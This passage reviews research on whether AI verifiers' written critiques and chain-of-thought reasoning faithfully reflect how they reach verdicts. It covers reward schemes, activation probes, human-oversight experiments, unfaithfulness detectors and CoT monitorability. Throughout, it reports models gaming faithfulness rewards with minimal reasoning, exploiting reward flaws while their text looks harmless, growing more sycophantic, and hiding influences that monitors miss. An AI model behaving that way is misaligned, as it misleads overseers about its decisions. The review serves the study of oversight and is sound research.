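For a solver with 3 billion parameters, CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure, sufficiency, fell on 17. To measure it, the researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. On tasks where both measures ended low, a solver that learned to answer without reasoning did about as well or slightly better. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an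 advantage of 18 percentage points.

On eight tasks where CIR and sufficiency were both near zero, the researchers fine-tuned the solver on a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR ended around 0.4 instead of 0.05. They also tried adding either CIR or sufficiency to the reward for a right answer. Either addition generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

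A similar reward failed in *Why2Speak*, which trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. The reward was

r = [decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the full reasoning and 1 if it didn't. The trained model's F1 was 0.549, compared with 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.536 with no further training. These differences were smaller than those between repeated training runs. Even the model's measured dependence on its reasoning did not improve.

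The reward seems to have tracked the presence of reasoning text rather than its content. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions than removing it did. Without reasoning, the untrained model speaks up almost every time, and any disruption of the reasoning pushes it back toward speaking up. A step verifier that defaults to "correct" would have a similar problem. Cutting its critique short would reverse most of its rejections but few of its approvals, so a correct rejection would usually earn the bonus even if its critique was poor.

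Reinforcement learning with the dependence reward raised the share of explanations that named the right kind of reason for speaking from 38% to 47%, but the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning about as much as before. Stated reasons can therefore become more accurate without decisions depending on them more, so the rise in meta-verification ratings can't show whether a verifier uses its reasons.

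Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another way truncation rewards go wrong in *CRoS*. They trained a small solver, Gemma-3-4B, on two kinds of puzzles. With CIR as part of the reward, its reasoning averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only answers were rewarded. Only 30% of the shorter texts explicitly derived the answer. The researchers suggest that a model can raise its score by writing so little useful reasoning that its answer becomes a guess, which changes easily when the text is cut. Accuracy fell by two points on new puzzles of the kinds used in training, but from 41.8% to 34.2% on unfamiliar kinds. This may explain why Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same tasks, saw no such drop.

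Rewarding a model for changing its answer when someone inserts a mistake had a different side effect. The model corrected itself in 12% of its reasoning texts, down from 18%. A verifier trained this way might learn not to write "wait, the 3 must multiply the 2 as well", since accepting the inserted mistake would earn it more reward.

To avoid adding or removing content, CRoS shuffles the lines of the reasoning. It computes

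F = ℓ(reasoning in order) − average of ℓ(shuffled reasoning),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, given the question and that version of the reasoning. Among correct attempts at the same question, those with a higher F earn more. This raised accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles to 46.8%. The model also acknowledged a planted hint in 34.0% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 18.8% after training on answers alone and 20.2% before training.

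However, the solver became more sycophantic. Its score on a measure that uses the same four types of hint rose from 0.106 before training to 0.218, and it declined unanswerable questions less often. If that score is the share of answers that hints changed, the share of all answers that a hint changed without acknowledgment rose from about 8% to 14%. A verifier trained this way might admit more often that a reviewer's remark had swayed it, but also be swayed more often without admitting it.

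CRoS would also need changes to suit step verifiers. It skips texts with fewer than four lines, which would exclude many critiques of a single step. A critique that contains "so this step is wrong" reveals the label in any order, so shuffling would barely change the label's probability. ℓ comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so F measures how strongly that copy depends on the order of the text. The trained model may behave differently.

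### Training the activations beneath the words

The methods so far reward a model for what it writes or for how its answer responds to changes in the text. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) trains the activations instead. A small language model writes a rationale and then a claim, and an external program, such as a proof checker or a Go engine, acts as the verifier and supplies the correct result. During training, an added classifier predicts this result from the activations over the rationale, and training on its errors updates both the classifier and the language model. If the classifier succeeds, information about the verdict is present in the activations while the model writes its reasons.

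On a task of explaining computer code, the classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the explanations did not match the code. Given a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest element, the model correctly tagged its running time as O(n²), or proportional to the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in O(n) time. The written explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

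Giving the classifier's errors up to 10,000 times more weight changed nothing. Training on these errors adjusts the activations, but the errors don't depend on the words the model then writes. Meta-verification has the opposite limitation, since its reward depends on the words and not on how the model reached its verdict. The code experiment exaggerates the mismatch, because the researchers deliberately paired programs with the wrong explanations in the training data. They also used only small models, with up to 124 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

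Ananthula and Kumarappan also describe a change to the network that prevents the claim from drawing directly on the input. In their version for Go, the claim's tokens can draw only on the explanation's tokens. Tapwal and colleagues used a prompt to request a verdict based only on the notes, and in a step verifier this change would enforce that restriction. But the explanation's tokens can still draw on the board, so their activations may carry facts about the position that the words leave out.

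## What an overseer can conclude from a critique

When Zhou and colleagues steered a verifier toward strictness, it wrote that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator. Used this way, the critique is an argument about the solution, and it is equally useful whether the verifier calculated the sum, guessed that 69 was wrong or copied the objection from elsewhere.

The sentence can also serve as testimony, since it implies that the verifier rejected the step because of the 69. A calculator can't confirm that claim. A rationalized critique can give a good argument for the verdict but a false account of how the verifier reached it. How much rationalization matters to an overseer, meaning a person or system that supervises the verifier, therefore depends on how the overseer uses the critique.

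### Correcting solutions and supplying feedback

Someone repairing a solution needs only the critique's argument. Once they have replaced 69 with 84, it doesn't matter what led the verifier to its verdict. Their problem is that many objections are wrong or point to the wrong place.

Mittal and Arike (2026) measured this in *C²-Faith* with 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. Three judges then looked for the altered step.

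In the test closest to a step verifier's task, each judge saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. The judges caught 83% to 95% of the altered steps but also rejected 10% to 30% of the original, sound steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors and also raised the most false alarms.

Results were worse when the judges had to find the bad step in a complete solution. The best of them, o4-mini, reported an error in 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 68%. It also reported errors in 40% of the unaltered ones. Given 100 altered and 100 unaltered solutions, it would flag about 134 and name the planted error in 68 of them, or about half. Some of its other objections may concern real flaws that the annotators missed, but probably not many.

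Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that each step follows from the previous ones, so their results are about how well a judge finds errors, not why it reaches its verdicts. Finding errors is what matters to someone correcting a solution.

Critiques used for training have to meet similar requirements. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which trains models to describe videos, requires critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive. A constructive critique explains how to fix an error as well as what is wrong. "The expansion is wrong" is an accurate critique of 3x − 2 = 12, but "the left side should be 3x − 6" is more useful to a model that has to revise the line. None of the three properties depends on why the critic objected.

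Using critiques in training can still make them weaker evidence of how the verifier decides. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews earlier work in which developers penalized models for bad reasoning in their written text. The models kept exploiting flaws in the reward while their text looked harmless. A developer who rewards critiques for looking sound should therefore rely on them less as explanations of the verifier's verdicts.

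### Acceptances give an overseer less to check

When a verifier rejects a step, it usually names a fault that the overseer can check. When it accepts one, it often writes only "This step is correct", which doesn't show whether it multiplied out a bracket, recognized a familiar pattern or deferred to a remark in the prompt. The overseer can test such an acceptance only by redoing the step, so the verifier has saved no work.

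Some acceptances include working that a reader can check. Before steering, Zhou and colleagues' verifier accepted the faulty simplification with the line x + 69 − 25 = x + 44, and a reader can spot the mistake from the 69. Developers could require the verifier to show its own working whenever it accepts a step, for example "3 × 2 = 6, which matches the 6 in the step". The verifier might still copy numbers from the solution instead of calculating them, but a reader could see the copied mistake.

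Showing the working doesn't help when the fault is an omission. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from sound solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of those steps removed, the average scores stayed around 3. The judges evidently mistook smooth text for complete solutions, though the size of the overrating is uncertain because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges.

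Meta-verification doesn't close this gap when, as in Shao and colleagues' automatic labeling, it skips analyses that report no issue.

An overseer can still estimate how often acceptances are wrong by checking a random sample. If 150 randomly chosen acceptances are all correct, the error rate among all acceptances is below about 3/150, or 2%, with 95% confidence. If the verifier accepted 850 of 1,000 steps, up to 17 of those acceptances could still be wrong. Planting known errors, as Mittal and Arike did, measures more directly how often the verifier misses errors, though planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

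### Finding biases and predicting verdicts

Critiques can suggest what a verifier is biased against, such as the decimals that Zhou and colleagues' verifier objected to. An overseer can test a suspected bias by giving the verifier the same step with the decimal and with the exact form. But an overseer cannot safely conclude that a feature had no influence because the critique omits it, since some judges in the Marioriyad studies followed a date label without mentioning it.

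Asking a model what influenced it isn't a reliable way to find out. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted words one at a time from four solver models' context and recorded which deletions changed the most probable next word. In one case, deleting "and" changed the next word from "complete" to "significant". They then asked each model whether deleting the word would change its prediction. Depending on the task, the two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of the words whose deletion had changed it, and the two Gemma models for 11% to 46%.

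Many of these influences are trivial. "Complete" had a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%, so a small influence was enough to reverse their order. When Jiang and colleagues tested whole responses, they counted a word as influential if deleting it noticeably changed the probability of the response, but they asked the model whether deleting it would change the response's claim or numbers. A model could correctly answer no even for a word they had counted as influential. The study shows that models are bad at reporting small influences on their wording, but it doesn't show that they don't know what decided their answers.

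Critiques do better as a basis for prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

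If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of its errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outside observer can't supply.

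But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

An explanation can help predict a model's behavior even if the model wrote it after deciding. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared reasoning that models wrote before answering with justifications they wrote afterward. Both helped other models predict those models' answers to related questions. The reasoning raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by an average of 30 points, and the later justifications raised it by 32. For a stronger predictor, the average gains were 15 and 16 points.

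The same could be true of a verifier. Suppose it rejects decimals at a glance and then writes "the answer should be exact". The critique is misleading about how the verifier reached its verdict, but it is still a good guide to what the verifier will do with the next decimal. Rationalization does the most harm when an overseer needs to know what caused one particular verdict, because a high average NSG can't show whether that verdict's critique is misleading.

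### Choosing verdicts for a person to review

An overseer who can't check every verdict has to choose which ones to send to a person, and how confident a critique sounds is a poor basis for that choice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) instead used agreement between repeated runs. Their Google DeepMind system checked whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

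The system was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried different ways of helping the human raters with the hard cases. Raters who saw the system's judgments, reasoning and evidence did well when the system was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the system was right, and did about as well as unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

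In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the full display with judgments and confidence scores made them less accurate.

A similar display for a step verifier would show a reviewer the calculation "−16 + 100 = 84" beside the original line, without the label or the commentary. The reviewer would then use the critique only as an argument. This works for rejections but helps little when an acceptance contains no working.

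### How explanations sway their readers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who can't check the argument. They asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. Each of the five groups had about 25 participants.

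| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Cases for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning made participants accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than four points. The groups were small, so the seven-point advantage of seeing both sides amounts to about seven judgments.

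The last column, the most relevant to testimony, shows participants' ratings of whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided case highest. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that case about an answer from a different model, DeepSeek-R1, so it couldn't have been a report of how R1 reasoned. People's sense that they understand a verdict is therefore no evidence that the critique explains it.

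Experts may also notice a mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than a correct rating (17%).

When the reader is another model, its ability matters a great deal. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether a solver's answers were right, with and without the solver's reasoning in view. On a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. The share that each judge accepted was:

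| Judge | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 32.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Reading the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to change a correct rejection to a wrong acceptance on 34.0% of all answers. Claude made that mistake on 0.6%, and on 16.6% it used the reasoning to find an error it had missed. But when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable solver, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers.

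Part of the effect came from fluency. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into the reasoning. When the statements came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. They had much less effect at the end. The judges weren't allowed to write out their own reasoning, and they read reasoning that supported an answer rather than a critique. Still, a weak model that checks a stronger verifier's critiques could easily be swayed by fluency in the same way.

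### Spotting unfaithful reasoning

If readers could recognize a rationalization, they could discard it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning in individual texts. Two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four solvers and marked those that seemed to justify a predetermined answer or whose steps didn't really connect to the answer. The experts agreed closely.

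A correct answer did not guarantee that a text was faithful. The experts marked 185 of the 790 texts that ended in a right answer as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer as faithful.

The best detector was usually a language model that read the whole text and judged whether it was faithful. The next table gives the F1 scores for algebra word problems, the task closest to a step verifier's work. It also includes random guessing and Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test.

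| Solver whose reasoning was tested | Random guess | Inserted mistake | Model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 59.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.1 | 42.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |

Detectors had lower F1 scores on reasoning from stronger solvers, and Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger solvers write more deceptively plausible reasoning. But F1 also falls when there are fewer unfaithful texts to find, as the low scores for random guessing suggest. Relative to random guessing, the model that read the text did about as well on Gemini's reasoning as on Llama's. The conclusion may still hold for some tasks, because on questions about common misconceptions the model beat guessing by 27 points for Llama but only 16 for Gemini.

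The labels are a bigger limitation because the experts saw only the text. A high score therefore means that a detector finds the same warning signs as a human reader, and a fluent rationalization without those signs would count as faithful. Shen and colleagues describe the signs as practical substitutes for the model's actual reasoning, which nobody can observe directly.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a method for detecting unfaithful reasoning from a model's activations. VERITAS gives an open model a question and a piece of reasoning, and records the model's activations in many layers at the ends of sentences and clauses. It translates the activations into the words they make the model more likely to write. It then finds the words that best separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning about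 the same question, and trains a simple classifier on how strongly each new text activates them.

Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.75 with one open model and 0.74 with another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. On the algebra problems, VERITAS scored 0.77 and 0.72, compared with 0.73 and 0.68 for an ordinary probe on the end of the text. Judges that read only the text did poorly, often close to guessing, but they were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The classifier kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy on a different subset of FaithCoT-Bench without retraining.

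However, the open models in VERITAS only reread the texts, most of which other models had written, including closed ones such as Gemini. The activations therefore show how a reader processes the text, not the computation that produced it, and they can reveal a writer's hidden reason only if it left some trace in the words. To detect that a verifier had settled on its verdict early, a researcher would need activations recorded from the verifier itself while it was working.

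### The case for reading, and its limits

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for oversight through written reasoning, which it calls a "new and fragile opportunity". According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, that case depends on training making the text useful for reaching the answer, not making it look a particular way. Rewarding a verifier for convincing critiques breaks that condition.

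Later measurements support the optimistic view up to a point. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning reveals far more than reading only its actions and outputs, that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, and that most leading models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that critics should ask whether reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than whether it always contains everything relevant. METR's experiments suggested that reasoning might contain enough.

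Researchers on the other side argue that written reasoning should count only as a claim to check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often give invalid reasoning with right answers to school mathematics problems, especially harder ones, even though nothing in the setup pressured them to hide anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* sorts cases into four levels by how much the model needs its written reasoning, and shows monitoring failures at the three lowest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) calls for measuring monitors under realistic conditions before anyone relies on them.

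Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between finding something and finding nothing. Suppose that a reviewer's remark sways 20% of a verifier's verdicts. If a critique admits to the remark's influence, the overseer has learned something important. If it doesn't, the chance that the remark still mattered is

0.20 × (1 − a) / (0.20 × (1 − a) + 0.80),

where a is the acknowledgment rate and the verifier never makes a false admission. At 25%, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a solver, the chance falls only from 20% to 16%. At 90%, close to the highest rate in Young's tests, it falls to 2.4%. So reading can be very informative about one verifier and nearly useless for clearing another, and an overseer has to measure the acknowledgment rate to know which case applies.

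The overseer also has to read everything the verifier wrote. Young found that solvers acknowledge hints much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, and a short summary of a long verification chain could likewise leave out the one sentence that mattered. Even the full text can omit an influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no acknowledgment in either the reasoning or the answer in 11.8% of the cases that a hint had influenced, and suggests that detecting such cases may require checking activations.

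### Practical checks and their costs

The available checks answer different questions, and some need access that an outside overseer won't have.

| Check | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the cited error | Whether the objection is true | Seconds for arithmetic, expert time for a gap in a proof |
| Correct the cited error and ask again | Whether the verdict follows the fault | A few extra critiques |
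| Repeat the verdict without a suspected cue | Whether the cue changes the verdict | Many extra critiques |
| Delete words from the prompt one at a time | Which words affect the output | One scoring pass per word |
| Compare the verdict with a probe | Whether the verdict was predictable before the critique | Access to activations and a set of past verdicts |
| Redo a random sample of accepted steps | How often acceptances are wrong | The full cost of checking each step |

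An overseer should first recompute the cited error, because this takes little work and shows whether the solution needs correcting. If the objection is false, the verdict has no support, though it may still be right because the step may contain some other error.

Testing a cue's effect by repeating the verdict without it takes many runs, because a verifier's verdicts vary from run to run. Suppose it rejects a step in 8 of 10 runs with a reviewer's remark in the prompt and in 3 of 10 runs without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so even 20 critiques are not quite enough to show that the remark affected the verdict on that step. Estimating a cue's effect across hundreds of steps takes fewer runs per step. The method works only for cues that someone thought to remove.

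An overseer can delete prompt words one at a time without first guessing which ones influenced the verdict. Jiang and colleagues' full procedure, which also generates a second response, takes two to three times as much computation as writing a single response. For a verifier, the overseer would record how much each deletion changes the probability of the critique and label. Most of the influential words would be ones that should matter, such as the numbers in the step, so a person would still have to pick out the ones that shouldn't.

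A trained probe takes very little compute to run. A probe for early commitment, which predicts the verdict from the activations just before the critique, can be trained on the verifier's own past verdicts. Detecting unfaithful text, as VERITAS does, requires expert labels, and nobody appears to have published any for step verifiers' critiques. Both methods need a model's activations, but a probe for early commitment needs the verifier's own, so it can't be used on verifiers available only through a commercial API.

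If the probe predicts a rejection with 97% confidence before the critique begins, the critique is weak evidence about how the verdict arose, although a different critique might still have changed the verdict. If the probe does no better than chance, the critique is stronger evidence, but the verifier's early leaning may be encoded somewhere the probe didn't read. Human review may be most useful when the probe and the verdict disagree, especially when the probe predicts a rejection and the verifier writes "this step is correct".
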